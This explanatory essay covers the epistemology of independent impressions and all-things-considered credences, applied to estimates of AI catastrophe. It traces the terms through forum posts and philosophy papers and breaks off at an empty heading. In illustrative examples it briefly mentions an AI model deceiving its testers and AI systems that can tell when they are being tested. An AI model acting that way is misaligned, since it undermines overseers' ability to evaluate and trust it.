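# Independent impressions and all-things-considered credences about AI catastrophe

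## The two estimates and where the distinction comes from

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A person's independent impression is the credence they reach from evidence and arguments, without counting other people's beliefs as evidence. Their all-things-considered credence is the one they hold after also giving weight to those beliefs. The terms come from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and from the neighbouring rationalist community, a loose network of bloggers and forum users who write about how to reason well. Both groups apply the distinction to many questions, but it suits AI catastrophe particularly well because nobody can look up the answer and it is much easier to adopt a well-known person's conclusion than to work through the argument for it.

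Suppose a software engineer spends a few weekends reading about whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The arguments seem to her to have gaps, and she puts the chance at 5%. She then hears that several friends, who have studied the subject for years and whose judgement she trusts, put it at 30% or higher. They offer no argument she hasn't already read, but she thinks they may well be seeing something she has missed, so she moves to 20%. If someone now asks her how likely the catastrophe is, she can honestly give either 5%, her estimate from the arguments alone, or 20%, the probability she would bet on. Someone who hears only "20%" will probably assume it came from her reading, without knowing that her friends' views account for fifteen of those twenty points, while someone who hears only "5%" will be surprised when she starts giving money to AI safety research.

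She deferred to her friends when she moved from 5% to 20%, because she was responding to their credences and not to their reasons. If one of them had shown her a mistake in her thinking, and correcting it had been enough on its own to bring her to 20%, she would not have deferred, and her independent impression would have risen too.

Deference can also lower an estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, gave both kinds of answer in a June 2024 question session with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He put the risk above 50% on his own reckoning, and at 10 to 20% after allowing for what others think.

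Figures like these are nicknamed p(doom), for "probability of doom". The term seems to date from a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, and it reached the newspapers in 2023. People who state a p(doom) are often answering different questions. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave about 50% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% for extinction. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, from September 2026, covers only extinction within the next decade. A month later Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, said 50% if someone builds superintelligence. A person who hears "50%" from Christiano and moves her credence in extinction towards it is deferring to an opinion he does not hold.

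### How the distinction got its name

The search for a term began with an argument about conformity. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, each subject judged the length of lines after hearing everyone else in the room, all working for the experimenter, give the same wrong answer. *Conformity Questions* (Finney, 2008), a post on the group blog Overcoming Bias, discussed a recent re-reading of the results. A quarter of the subjects never went along with the crowd in twelve trials, and only 5% went along every time. Hal Finney, unusually, was dismayed that so few people conformed. He argued that you should conform when eight people deny what you see, since in the great majority of such situations the eight have probably been right and the one wrong.

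Advice like that makes trouble for anyone who hopes to learn from a crowd. If each of the eight has already conformed to the others, their agreement may amount to one person's eyesight. Rolf Nelson, a commenter under the post, complained that people had no accepted term for what each person thought before factoring in everyone else, as the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Independent impression* (2022) recounts. (The same discussion brought up a related point about Asch. Many of the subjects who went along told him afterwards that they still believed their own eyes. They had changed what they said and not what they thought, so in the sense used here they had not deferred.)

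Finney took up the complaint the same day. Finney (2008), *Naming Beliefs*, used the example of guessing how many beans are in a jar. If people call out their guesses in turn, the earlier guesses influence the later ones, perhaps without the guessers noticing, and the answers are less accurate. If everyone writes down a number first, the guesses stay independent and are more accurate on average. Finney cited no particular experiment for this. Someone can also count the beans afterwards, whereas no one can check a probability of extinction that way. The example still shows why he thought unadjusted opinions were more useful to hear, even for someone who intends to follow the majority, because a majority is only worth following if its members have not all copied one another.

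The closest existing phrase Finney could find was "devil's advocacy", but he admitted that it missed the idea. A devil's advocate argues a side whether or not it persuades him, whereas the engineer's 5% is what the arguments seem to her to support. Finney asked his readers for a better term. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known proponent of the view that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, suggested "independent impression", "initial thought" and "uncorrected impression". The economist Robin Hanson offered "independent belief" and "first impression". Anna Salamon and some others backed Yudkowsky's first suggestion, but the thread reached no clear agreement. One commenter defended hypocrites, arguing that a person who argues for an unpopular position while following the majority in practice keeps ideas in circulation that would otherwise find little support. Under the later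 norms, people can still say one thing and act on another, but they avoid hypocrisy by announcing that they are doing so.

A year later, Salamon and Rayhawk (2009) took up the idea in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*. People wash their hands partly to avoid infecting others, and Salamon and Rayhawk asked which habits of speech would similarly keep bad ideas from spreading, even when speakers cannot tell which of their own ideas are bad. One candidate was to pass on only what you have checked yourself. This would stop a belief from surviving merely because many people hold it, but they saw an enormous drawback, since anyone can check so little first-hand. They preferred Nelson's remedy, which was to keep sharing both kinds of opinion but label them as "individual impressions", which rest only on evidence the speaker has verified, or "beliefs", which also take into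 account other people's impressions. They hoped the labels would let a community benefit from its members' evidence without circular reasoning, in which two people each believe something because the other does.

Their definition is much stricter than the current one. The engineer has run no experiments on AI systems and has only read what other people wrote, so under the 2009 wording her 5% would hardly count as an impression. Hanson immediately asked where to draw the line between checking something oneself and half-remembering an encyclopedia, and people still ask what makes an impression independent.

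Little happened for the next eight years, until two writers used the distinction within weeks of each other. In *Impression track records*, Katja Grace (2017) wanted to know whose judgement deserves weight. She distinguishes her impression, which is what seems true to her before she takes other people's views into account, from her belief, which is what she would bet on. In her example, a friend describes a new project that she thinks is stupid and doomed. Several other friends who do similar work are excited about it, so she concludes that it will probably succeed, though it still doesn't look exciting to her.

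Grace suggested that people track the accuracy of their impressions as well as their beliefs. Having good hunches and being good at combining everybody's hunches may be quite different skills, and a record of beliefs mixes the two. She also explained why records of impressions are scarce. People whose impression differs from their belief already suspect the impression is wrong, so advertising it is likely to make them look bad. This seems a real obstacle to any norm of reporting impressions, because the people whose own views depart furthest from the consensus have the most to contribute and also the most to lose by stating them.

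Gregory Lewis (2017, *In defence of epistemic modesty*) came to the same distinction from the other direction, by arguing that people should defer so much that their own conviction counts for no more than that of one other equally reliable person. But people who defer this much need to know what each of them thought beforehand, or they will count some opinions twice. Lewis therefore separated "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered", so that a person can say 0.8 by her own lights and 0.6 after allowing for her peers. He found it ironic that the 0.8 is usually more useful to announce, because it helps other people do their own averaging, while the 0.6 is mostly for private use. Claire Zabel pointed out in a comment that his two credences were the same as independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs, which are the names that stuck.

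### Aird's norms

The text that people now link to is *Independent impressions*, a short post by MichaelA (2021), the forum name of the researcher Michael Aird, published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 26 September 2021. Aird did not claim the idea was original, but wanted to give a clear statement of it that others could point to. He defined an independent impression as essentially what you would believe if you were not updating on peer disagreement, meaning your knowledge of what other people believe and how far you trust their judgement. The impression may take into account their reasons, as far as you know them, and excludes only the fact that they hold the view.

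Aird then described his own practice and recommended it to others. He tries to keep track of his independent impressions separately from his all-things-considered beliefs, to feel comfortable reporting an impression even when he knows that people with more expertise disagree, and to make clear which of the two he is giving whenever he offers an opinion. He always tries to base decisions on his all-things-considered beliefs. The engineer would therefore say over dinner that her own impression is 5% but that she would bet at 20%, and then use the 20% when considering whether to change careers.

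Aird's own example uses no numbers. His impression was that an unrecoverable dystopia, a permanently bad future in which humanity survives, might plausibly be more likely than extinction, and that people should give such risks more priority than they do. He had noticed that few people who have thought hard about existential risk seem to agree, so he moved his all-things-considered belief some way towards theirs and used that adjusted belief to guide his research and career. He still thought it useful to state his impression sometimes, because he feared that if nobody in his position ever did, beliefs in his communities might become too certain and too similar.

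A reader proposed "inside beliefs" and "outside beliefs" as better names. Aird replied that "outside belief" sounds like a belief built only from other people's opinions, whereas his all-things-considered belief also takes his independent impression into account. The names are also too similar to "inside view" and "outside view", which contrast reasoning from the details of a case with reasoning from how similar cases have turned out. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% because past technologies have not ended civilisation is taking an outside view, but the 1% is still an independent impression if she consulted nobody.

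In that exchange, Aird also did not go as far as Lewis, who preferred announcing the unadjusted figure. Aird wrote that the choice of which estimate to report depends on the context, and he mostly wanted people to be willing to give either one and to say which it was.

### Two claims for keeping the estimates apart

Aird's reason for these norms was that they help a group avoid information cascades, in which people sensibly follow those who went before them until their own information stops reaching anyone else. Suppose the engineer tells a colleague only "20%". The colleague, who has already spoken to the same friends, may count her as another voice on their side and raise his own estimate again, although her only new information was her 5%. If she had reported the 5%, he could have counted her once and the friends once. Stating impressions is thus supposed to stop a community from treating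 a few people's opinions as many. Aird called this one rationale among others and argued for it in a couple of sentences, without data.

The other claim, about fear, has no such founding text, and Aird wrote nothing about it. The closest is Garfinkel (2022), *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, written after Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought that a decent number of people had become more frightened than they needed to be, and that too much deference to a few highly visible figures, direct or second-hand, might be an important cause. He worried most about newcomers, who may not know how widely opinions vary. He also listed anxiety and alienation among the likely results of excessively high credences in doom. He based his view on his own impression and some anecdotes that had troubled him. He added that he was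 not telling anyone to be calm, but wanted people who were afraid to have good enough reasons.

Garfinkel proposed deferring less to Yudkowsky in particular, not keeping two estimates. Arguing from his worry to separating the estimates requires assuming that a frightened person who works out her independent impression will often find it much lower than her previous figure, that she will then see how much of her fear rests on other people's say-so, and that seeing this will ease the fear. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. The engineer whose independent impression is 5% is still supposed, by Aird's own norm, to act on her all-things-considered credence of 20%, and it isn't obvious why her fear should follow the smaller number when her decisions follow the larger. The independent impression can also be the higher of the two, as Hinton's answers show.

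## What makes an impression independent

The engineer based her 5% on the arguments alone, but other people wrote all those arguments, and she cannot check most of the facts in them. So it isn't obvious what makes the figure hers. The philosopher Zach Barnett has worked out a careful answer, using the term "inclination" for the independent impression.

*Six Roles for Inclination* (Barnett 2024) begins with Ash, who solves a logic problem in a team contest and gets the answer p. She then glimpses the answer sheet of Violet, the team's star, and sees not-p. Violet has the better record, so Ash concludes that not-p is probably right, but when she thinks about the problem itself, she is still drawn to p. To define this remaining pull, Barnett divides Ash's evidence in two. The core evidence is the problem and anything else that bears on it, and the testimonial evidence is other people's opinions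 about whether p is true. (Barnett admits that "testimonial" is slightly off, since Ash peeked at Violet's answer.) Ash's impression is her own assessment of the core evidence, but several natural ways of defining "her own assessment" fail.

### Definitions that fail

Defining Ash's impression as her belief about what the core evidence supports would not make it independent of Violet's opinion. Ash knows that a logic problem supports its correct answer, whatever that is, and she thinks Violet's answer, not-p, is probably correct. She therefore believes that the core evidence probably supports not-p, even though she gets p when she tries the problem herself.

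The same thing can happen with AI, although no argument about AI catastrophe settles the matter as a proof would. The engineer suspects that her friends have seen something in the arguments that she missed. If someone asks her how strongly those arguments, properly understood, point to a catastrophe, she may well say 20%. She would be answering honestly, but the questioner would learn nothing about her impression.

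The usual definitions on the forums describe what a person would believe in a counterfactual situation. Finney wrote in 2008 of the beliefs we would have had if other people's disagreement hadn't persuaded us, and Aird's definition has the same form. But the counterfactual situation may differ from the real one in ways that have nothing to do with the question. In Barnett's example, Ash always looks at her teammates' answers unless she is the only one there, and on those days she is too anxious to come up with an answer. If she had only the core evidence, she would therefore have no answer. But she does have one, because she has just worked through the problem and got p.

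Readers of AI arguments can be in a similar position. Someone might finish a long essay about AI killing everyone only because she knows that a Nobel laureate takes the idea seriously. Having read it with some care, she thinks the argument deserves 10%. That is her impression, even though she would have closed the page and put the chance near zero if she hadn't known about the laureate. Aird's definition does include the word "essentially", and his wording works well enough in ordinary conversation, where few people are in a position as unusual as Ash's.

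Adding that the imagined Ash reasons perfectly, so that her anxiety no longer matters, does not repair the counterfactual. A perfect reasoner reaches whatever answer the core evidence supports, and Ash already thinks that this is probably Violet's answer, so under the amended definition she would again have to defer to Violet. The result would be even stranger with AI, because a person who wants to know what a flawless reasoner would conclude about extinction would be sensible to ask other people, and an independent impression is supposed to leave their opinions out.

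### Setting evidence aside

Barnett's own proposal is that the impression is a conditional judgement. Most conditional judgements add something to what we know, as when someone says that if a candidate wins Ohio she will win the presidency, but some take something away. For example, a judge may tell jurors to ignore a video they have seen because the police obtained it without a warrant. The jurors may still be quite sure that the defendant is guilty, but they have to say what the rest of the evidence shows. Ash does the same with Violet's answer sheet, judging now how things look with the testimonial evidence set aside.

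The word "now" distinguishes this proposal from the counterfactual one. Barnett illustrates the difference with the crude theory that beliefs are dispositions to bet. On that theory, Ash's impression is her present willingness to take a bet on p that takes effect only if the evidence from Violet's disagreement is lost. Because she places the bet now, it doesn't matter what she would be like in that situation, even if she would be too anxious to think.

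Let D be the catastrophe, C the engineer's core evidence and T what she knows about her friends' credences. Her impression is P(D | C) = 0.05 and her all-things-considered credence is P(D | C, T) = 0.20. P has to stand for her own fallible judgement, because textbook probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1. An Ash who followed that theory perfectly could never have been unsure about a logic problem and would have had nothing to learn from Violet.

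Barnett concedes that the idea of losing evidence is somewhat obscure and that epistemologists argue about it. Nobody has made the idea precise, but the proposal relies on it in a way philosophers already do when they measure how strongly a known fact supports a theory. A scientist who already knows a fact can't become more confident in a theory by learning it, yet the fact may support the theory strongly. A natural way to measure that support is to consider how far her confidence would fall if she no longer had the fact as evidence.

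### How disagreement can change an impression

Barnett thinks an independent impression should sometimes change when someone disagrees, and he uses two cases to show when.

In the case he calls Tautology, Ash and Violet have to say whether p is a tautology. Ash draws up a truth table, a chart of every combination of true and false, and finds that p is true on every line. She remembers that "tautology" means a logical truth, so she answers yes. Violet says no. Ash trusts her truth table but is less sure of her vocabulary, so she decides that "tautology" probably means a contradiction. With that new belief, she can reach Violet's answer by her own reasoning.

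Barnett holds that Ash's impression is still yes. Setting a piece of evidence aside also means setting aside whatever depended on it, and Ash's only reason to doubt her vocabulary was that Violet disagreed. So when Ash sets aside Violet's answer, she also sets aside the doubt and is left with her original recollection.

In Double-checking, Violet's answer again conflicts with Ash's, but this time Ash rechecks her work, finds a mistake, and derives not-p from beginning to end. Violet's disagreement caused Ash's impression to change, since Ash would not otherwise have rechecked, but it is not part of Ash's reason for the new answer.

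Suppose the engineer said 5% partly because she thought testing would probably reveal a dangerous AI system. When she hears her friends' 30%, she infers that they trust testing much less than she does, and she thinks they are probably right. She reworks the argument with a gloomier view of testing and gets 20%. Her impression is still 5%, even though she reworked a technical argument, because her only reason for the gloomier view is her friends' number. If she had instead gone back to her reading and noticed that the argument was about systems that can tell when they are being tested, she would have found a gap in her own reasoning. Her impression would then rise, even if her friends later changed their minds.

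These two episodes look alike to an observer, and in a subject like AI, the person forming the view may also find them hard to tell apart. Ash had one shaky background belief, but a credence in catastrophe depends on dozens, about how fast AI will improve, how companies will behave under pressure and whether safety methods will keep working. A respected person's pessimism can shift any of these beliefs a little without supplying a reason.

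Checking doesn't always bring the two estimates together. Barnett also describes someone who gets 3 for a mathematics problem, finds 4 in the back of the book, checks two or three more times and still gets 3. This person should believe 4 while admitting that their own reasoning still leads to 3. An explanation could change that impression. Barnett says trade deficits have always struck him as bad for a country, although he accepts economists' word that they can be beneficial. If an economist explained the argument to him step by step, his impression would probably change, whereas the consensus alone can change only his belief.

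### First guesses, solitary views and inside views

An independent impression doesn't have to be a person's first opinion. In another version of the story, Ash sees Violet's answer, not-p, before looking at the problem, so her initial opinion is also not-p. She then works through the problem and gets p. Her independent impression is p, even though it came second. This is why "first impression" and "initial thought", which Finney's readers suggested in 2008, would have been poor names. The distinction matters for AI because many people now hear that famous scientists are worried long before they meet an argument, and they could never form an independent impression if it had to come first.

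A person doesn't have to form an independent impression in isolation, and doing so would leave out most of the evidence. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) asked people who gave a date for the arrival of powerful AI to say whose views they were adopting. When a commenter spoke of deferring to good ideas, Clarke replied that this isn't deference, and that independent impressions can and should draw on other people's arguments.

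An independent impression also differs from an inside view, which considers only the details of the case. Aird pointed out that an impression can rest on an outside view, and that the people who disagree with you may rely on inside views.

Someone might work through a chain of premises about how AI could escape human control and arrive at a 40% chance of catastrophe. She then reflects that earlier predictions of the end of the world have all failed, and lowers her estimate to 25%. When she learns that professional forecasters give much lower figures, she settles on 15%. Her inside view is 40%, her independent impression is 25% and her all-things-considered credence is 15%. If she reports 40% as her independent impression, she leaves out the record of failed predictions, which persuaded her without relying on anyone's authority. Similarly, if an engineer moves towards her friends' estimate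 of 30%, which came from a detailed model she has never studied, she is deferring to their inside view and hasn't gained one of her own.

### Trying the definition on readers

A reader may find a pessimist's argument that AI will probably kill everyone convincing, and be able to restate it and answer objections to it. Her high credence is an independent impression if it rests on the premises and what follows from them, even though the pessimist supplied all the ideas. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, would say that she has direct justification. She accepts the premises and sees how strongly they support the conclusion, without needing an opinion about the pessimist.

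Being able to restate the argument is good evidence that an impression is independent, but doesn't guarantee it. A capable debater can defend a case she finds unconvincing, and a devoted follower can memorize all the replies. A test for telling the follower from the convinced reader can be adapted from a case elsewhere in Barnett's paper, in which one friend becomes convinced that another's answer was a random guess. A reader can imagine learning that the pessimist wrote the essay for a bet and believes none of it. If the argument suddenly seems weak to her, she was relying on the author, but if it still seems sound, she was persuaded by the argument itself.

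A reader might repeat a pessimist's technical reasons but drop them if the pessimist did. A commenter under Clarke's post described this mistake. Someone tells you that AI is so many years away for certain technical reasons, and you think you are updating on the reasons when you are using them as excuses to defer to the speaker. The commenter thought that what people take for technical evidence is nearly always at least partly testimony. The thread contains no data to support "nearly always", though one participant admitted to having made this mistake many times.

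Goldman's paper helps explain why the disguise works so well. Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a layperson can't assess from her own knowledge. She can still notice how the expert argues. If one side in a debate has a rebuttal to every point and the other side has none, she may reasonably infer that the first side knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman calls this indirect justification. He thinks it can be legitimate, but warns that quick, polished answers may show only practice at debating. Someone who comes away from a podcast feeling that the pessimist "had an answer to everything" may have learned something useful about the pessimist's expertise. That should affect her all-things-considered credence but not her impression.

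Asking whether a reader would drop her reasons if the pessimist whose essay she read dropped them is a good test of independence, but it shouldn't become the definition, for the same reason that the counterfactual definitions failed. A reader who hears that the pessimist has recanted might go back to the essay, find the flaw and change her mind. That double-checking wouldn't show that her earlier view was borrowed, but changing her mind on the news alone would be evidence that it was.

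Many people get a number by putting their own estimates into someone else's model. In one of Clarke's examples of clear reporting, an imaginary speaker uses bio anchors, a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive by comparing the computing power needed to train it with quantities from biology. After half an hour's reflection, the speaker has put in their own numbers and got a median date of 2030, but they don't know Cotra's report well enough to say whether they accept its assumptions. Their impression is therefore only that the median date is about 2030 if the framework is roughly right.

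A model's structure can affect the result as much as the inputs do. Suppose a reader tends to give 80% to any step that sounds likely. If an author breaks the path to catastrophe into four steps, each conditional on the ones before, the reader gets 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With six steps, the same habit gives about 26%. People who have spent half an hour on the question probably don't adjust their inputs to suit the number of steps, as a perfectly consistent reader would. And if the author has left out a way things might turn out well, the reader can't correct the omission by changing the inputs. A reader who has checked the structure and would defend it can report the result as her own impression. Otherwise she should say whose model it is.

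A reader may have carefully considered every argument she has met, but all of them may have come from one side. The same commenter suggested asking how you came to be in the conversation, and whether the speaker would have told you the counterarguments if they knew of any. By Barnett's standard this reader's impression seems to be independent, because she relies on arguments and not on anyone's opinion. But other people's opinions decided which arguments reached her, so her impression may resemble theirs almost as closely as if she had deferred to them. A reader who has met only sceptics has the same problem.

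An advocate chose her reading list, and she can allow for that in her impression without deferring to anyone, because it is a fact about how she got her evidence. She would make the same kind of allowance if a drug company had published only its successful trials. She might lower a credence of 40% to 30% because there are probably good objections she hasn't seen. It would be better to find those objections, since a correction for unseen arguments is largely guesswork.

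### Hanson's objection

All these readers, including the one with the best claim to independence, depend on things that other people told them, which again raises Hanson's question about the half-remembered encyclopedia. In *Comment on 'The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice'*, Hanson (2009) called marking direct and indirect evidence the most promising concrete suggestion in Salamon and Rayhawk's post. But he doubted that any single line between the two would do, because there is "a whole range of indirection".

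One reply in the thread was about languages that require speakers to mark how they know what they are saying. Eastern Pomo, a language of northern California, has four verb endings for this: one each for what the speaker sensed other than by sight, inferred, heard from others, and knows directly. So people can sort their evidence into a few rough classes as they talk. A credence in AI catastrophe is harder to sort this way because it rests on many statements with different sources, and a verb ending marks the source of only one statement.

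Barnett and Aird's later definition avoids the problem in Hanson's example because it excludes only other people's opinions on the question at hand. The speaker doesn't need to have verified anything, so a fact from an encyclopedia can count as core evidence even if she remembers it vaguely. The engineer may rely on a published experiment that she could never repeat.

But the same difficulty arises with the premises behind her estimate. Suppose she reads that an AI model deceived its testers in an experiment. That report is core evidence. She also reads that the experimenters think future models will deceive people more often, and that most forecasters expect such models within five years. Both are opinions, though not about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and her 5% depends on them. Without them she has very little to reason with, but if she keeps them, she could in principle take every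 premise on trust, multiply the experts' probabilities together and call the answer independent.

Some opinions also seem both to belong in an independent impression and to be excluded from it. Barnett ends his paper with a historian who thinks that a dead philosopher held some doctrine, partly because the philosopher's contemporaries thought so. Their view is an opinion on the question the historian is studying, so under the definition he should set it aside. Yet he is plainly entitled to use it, especially if they had talked with the philosopher, which he can't do. Barnett grants this and says that the account needs more work. Employees of AI companies who have used unreleased models are in much the same position as the contemporaries. When one of them says that what she has seen has frightened her, her fear may be the only indication outsiders can get of what she saw.

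Opinions about AI risk can also matter because the people who hold them may act on them. If the heads of the leading companies think a catastrophe is likely, they may spend more on preventing it, and a reader can sensibly lower her credence a little for that reason. Her impression can include this prediction about what they will do and still be independent, as long as she doesn't also treat their opinion as evidence that they are right.

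### Independence by degrees

Hanson's range suggests that independence comes in degrees. *Belief Dependence*, an earlier paper by Barnett, gives a way to measure something close to independence, though it concerns the relation between two people's opinions rather than one person's reasons. Its central idea is that a second opinion adds less the more confidently you could have predicted it from the first before hearing it.

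Suppose Beth is right five times in six on a yes-or-no question, and there is no other evidence about the answer. If Chad copies her blindly, his agreement adds nothing, and the chance that their answer is right stays at about 83%. If he copies her but checks the work, with an even chance of catching and correcting any mistake, and still agrees, the chance rises to 10/11, or about 91%. If he is as reliable as Beth and works alone, so that his mistakes are unrelated to hers, their agreement raises it to 25/26, or about 96%. Chad's agreement after checking therefore adds some evidence, even though he borrowed the answer. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, whose argument Barnett is answering, calls this sort of critical reliance on another person "autonomous."

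The same measure covers people who do the opposite of someone else. If Chad always writes the opposite of Beth's answer, his opinion depends completely on hers. A commenter under Clarke's post saw a similar risk among people who worry about AI. When a well-known sceptic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that current methods can't produce human-level AI, these people may become more confident that it is coming soon, because nobody around them takes him seriously. Someone who moves away from a view because of who holds it is using testimonial evidence, just as someone who defers is, and has to set that evidence aside when forming an impression.

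Two opinions can be dependent even if the people who hold them have never been in contact. In an example from Barnett, millions of people judge the sex of chickens by the way they strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. They may each have discovered it alone, and none of them has deferred to anyone. Still, if a million of them say that a chicken is male, an observer should be exactly as confident as if one of them had said it, because the others were certain to give the same answer. People who form their views of AI risk from the same few books and essays are in a milder version of this position. Each can have an independent impression in the full sense of Barnett's later paper, but together their impressions may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of unrelated opinions would. The definition requires only that each person set aside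 what the others believe, so the word "independent" is misleading if it is taken to mean that people's impressions are independent of one another.

So it seems best to apply Barnett's test strictly to each reason and treat the resulting credence as more or less independent. The engineer can ask of each premise whether she would still accept it if she set aside what people think of it. She will say yes for some premises and no for others, and although no formula turns those answers into a percentage of independence, she can still report the mixture. Clarke's sample statements range from putting one's own numbers into a borrowed model, to simply deferring to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most, to having no view and not knowing whom to trust. The engineer might say that her impression is 5%, that she worked through the arguments about control herself, and that she took the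 arrival dates from forecasters.

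## Forming the all-things-considered credence and acting on it

Once the engineer has formed her independent impression of 5%, she has to decide how far to move toward her friends' 30%. She settled on 20%, but she could have gone all the way to 30% or stayed at 5%. Lewis argues from symmetry that she should give her own view no special weight.

### The symmetry argument

Suppose Adam and Beatrice disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They are epistemic peers, meaning they are equally likely to be right about it. They have shared all their reasons, but Adam still puts the chance at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. Oliver can't identify trees, but he knows both figures and that Adam and Beatrice are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either of them, so he says 0.6. Lewis argues that if they did this with ten thousand trees, Oliver would make smaller errors by averaging the two figures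 than by leaning towards Adam or Beatrice.

Adam knows everything that Oliver knows. Adam also finds the shape of the leaves convincing, but Beatrice has looked at the same leaves and doesn't. Since Adam and Beatrice are peers, he is as likely to be mistaken as she is. The right credence, given what they both know, can't depend on which of them holds it, so both should move to 0.6.

Lewis argues that the 0.8 already sums up what Adam knows about leaves, so Adam isn't throwing that knowledge away by moving to 0.6, though he may feel that he is. If he then raised the 0.6 to 0.7 because the leaves look so much like an oak's, he would be counting them twice. If Adam had a hidden bias towards oaks, Beatrice would have done better to stay at 0.4. But if nobody could have known about the bias, her success would have been luck.

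The more peers a person has, the less her own view matters. Lewis compares people to cheap thermometers. If their errors are unrelated and scatter around the true value, the average of ten readings is typically about three times as accurate as a single reading, and the average of a hundred is ten times as accurate. Someone with ninety-nine peers should therefore give her own impression 1% of the weight. She should give it even less if the others are more reliable than she is, just as someone with a sundial can ignore it after asking someone with an atomic clock.

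By this standard, the engineer hasn't deferred enough. Her credence of 20% gives her own impression 40% of the weight. If she and her three friends were all peers, averaging her 5% with their 30% each would give 23.75%, and because her friends have studied the subject for years, Lewis would want her closer to 30%.

Lewis's argument depends on Adam and Beatrice being peers, which someone could test by recording how often each is right about trees. Nobody has a record of being right about AI catastrophe, so the engineer has to judge her friends by how they argue and how well they have done on other questions. She can't hold their 30% against them just because it seems too high to her, since they could do the same with her 5%.

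### Objections to modesty

Lewis calls his position epistemic modesty, and it seems to oblige anyone who adopts it to give it up. A modest person should defer to the majority of experts, and Lewis admits that only a minority of the people who might count as experts on the question, such as epistemologists, hold views like his. He offers two replies that he calls incomplete. First, his opponents may mean only that people are entitled to stand firm, not that standing firm makes them more accurate. Second, many theories go wrong when applied to themselves, including the milder advice to give other people's views some weight. He therefore proposes being modest about everything except modesty itself, and concedes that this exception is inelegant.

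The philosopher Adam Elga had already suggested an exemption of this kind. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, explains why it is awkward. A philosopher arrives at modesty by much the same thinking as her other philosophical views, so if she should doubt those views because able people reject them, she should doubt modesty too. Christensen would let her doubt it. He imagines a student, Modini, who believes modestly and then meets some older students who think that a rational person follows her own judgement and ignores evidence of her own fallibility. Modini considers them better philosophers than herself, so she concludes that they are probably right, but she keeps deferring.

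Modini now believes things in a way that she thinks is probably irrational, which sounds absurd. Christensen contrasts her with someone who does a calculation and then learns that he is short of oxygen. He should lose confidence in his answer because people short of oxygen often get such answers wrong, whatever he takes "rational" to mean. Modini has learned only that her beliefs fail to meet the older students' standard, which gives her no reason to expect any particular belief to be false. This seems a better defence than the exemption because it doesn't require a modest person to be certain of one disputed theory, though it won't persuade anyone who isn't already modest.

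A modest person also needs to know whom to defer to. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether there would soon be explosives vastly more powerful than any then in use. Experts on explosives would mostly have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose the physicists, an outsider has to see that the question is about physics, which is the kind of judgement she was supposed to avoid by being modest. Lewis grants that strong modesty works less well in such cases. He also worries that people have so many choices to make that they can end up at the answer they already liked.

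He still thinks an outsider can make some progress without learning the physics. She can find out whether the two groups have talked and which one changed its mind, or what a third party with access to both decided. The American and German governments both acted as if the physicists were right. She can also work out for herself which considerations matter and defer only on how strong each one is. In Lewis's example, astronomers thought space travel was infeasible. They agreed with the early rocket scientists about the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but weren't experts on whether anyone could produce it.

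When even this fails, Lewis recommends having little confidence in any answer. That advice is hard to follow when the answer is itself a probability. If the engineer doesn't know whose figure for AI catastrophe to trust, she still has to hold some figure, and her ignorance doesn't determine whether it should be 50% or 1%.

Other critics accept that experts usually know best but think an outsider can sometimes tell in advance where they will fail. Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, that this depends on whether anyone gains by being right. He would not second-guess the short-term price of Microsoft shares, because anyone who finds a mistake in it can make a fortune by trading, which corrects the price. Similarly, someone who thinks they see a $20 bill that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station has reason to doubt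 it, because a passerby would have picked it up.

The Bank of Japan was different because a single committee controlled the country's money supply, its members earned no bonus if the economy grew, and an outsider who noticed a mistake could neither correct it nor profit from it. So Yudkowsky wasn't surprised when economics bloggers he trusted, including Scott Sumner, said the Bank was creating far too little money. He concluded its policy was costing Japan trillions of dollars. In 2013, under a new governor, the Bank set out to double the money supply, and Yudkowsky took the 2.3% growth that followed as confirmation.

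Yudkowsky admits that he picked the example because it suited him, and that the friend who challenged him about Japan had recently won money from him by betting that AI would improve faster than he expected. The example may also be wrong. Matthew Barnett's *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* argues that growth after 2013 was far too weak to suggest that the Bank of Japan had corrected a mistake worth trillions. Inflation also stayed low, so perhaps nobody ever fully tried the policy Yudkowsky favoured. His point about incentives could still be right, but using it to overrule experts also requires judging the particular case correctly, and here Yudkowsky seems to have been too confident that events had proved him right.

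Lewis's general reply to anyone who explains why the experts are wrong is to ask, "How are you better?" Drug companies have strong reasons to exaggerate, but favourable evidence is easier to produce for a drug that works, so even their research leans somewhat towards the truth. An amateur may share the experts' biases without having their knowledge. Lewis's impression, for which he offers no count, is that even people with a reputation for being right against the consensus are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. When such a person disagrees with the experts, Lewis would become less confident in the consensus without adopting the dissenter's view.

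The engineer has reason to be suspicious of both sides on AI. People who are paid to build it may prefer to think it is safe, and most people who work on preventing a catastrophe chose that work because they already thought one was likely. She can discount both groups' opinions a little, but she still won't have a probability of catastrophe.

### Three ways to combine 5% and 50%

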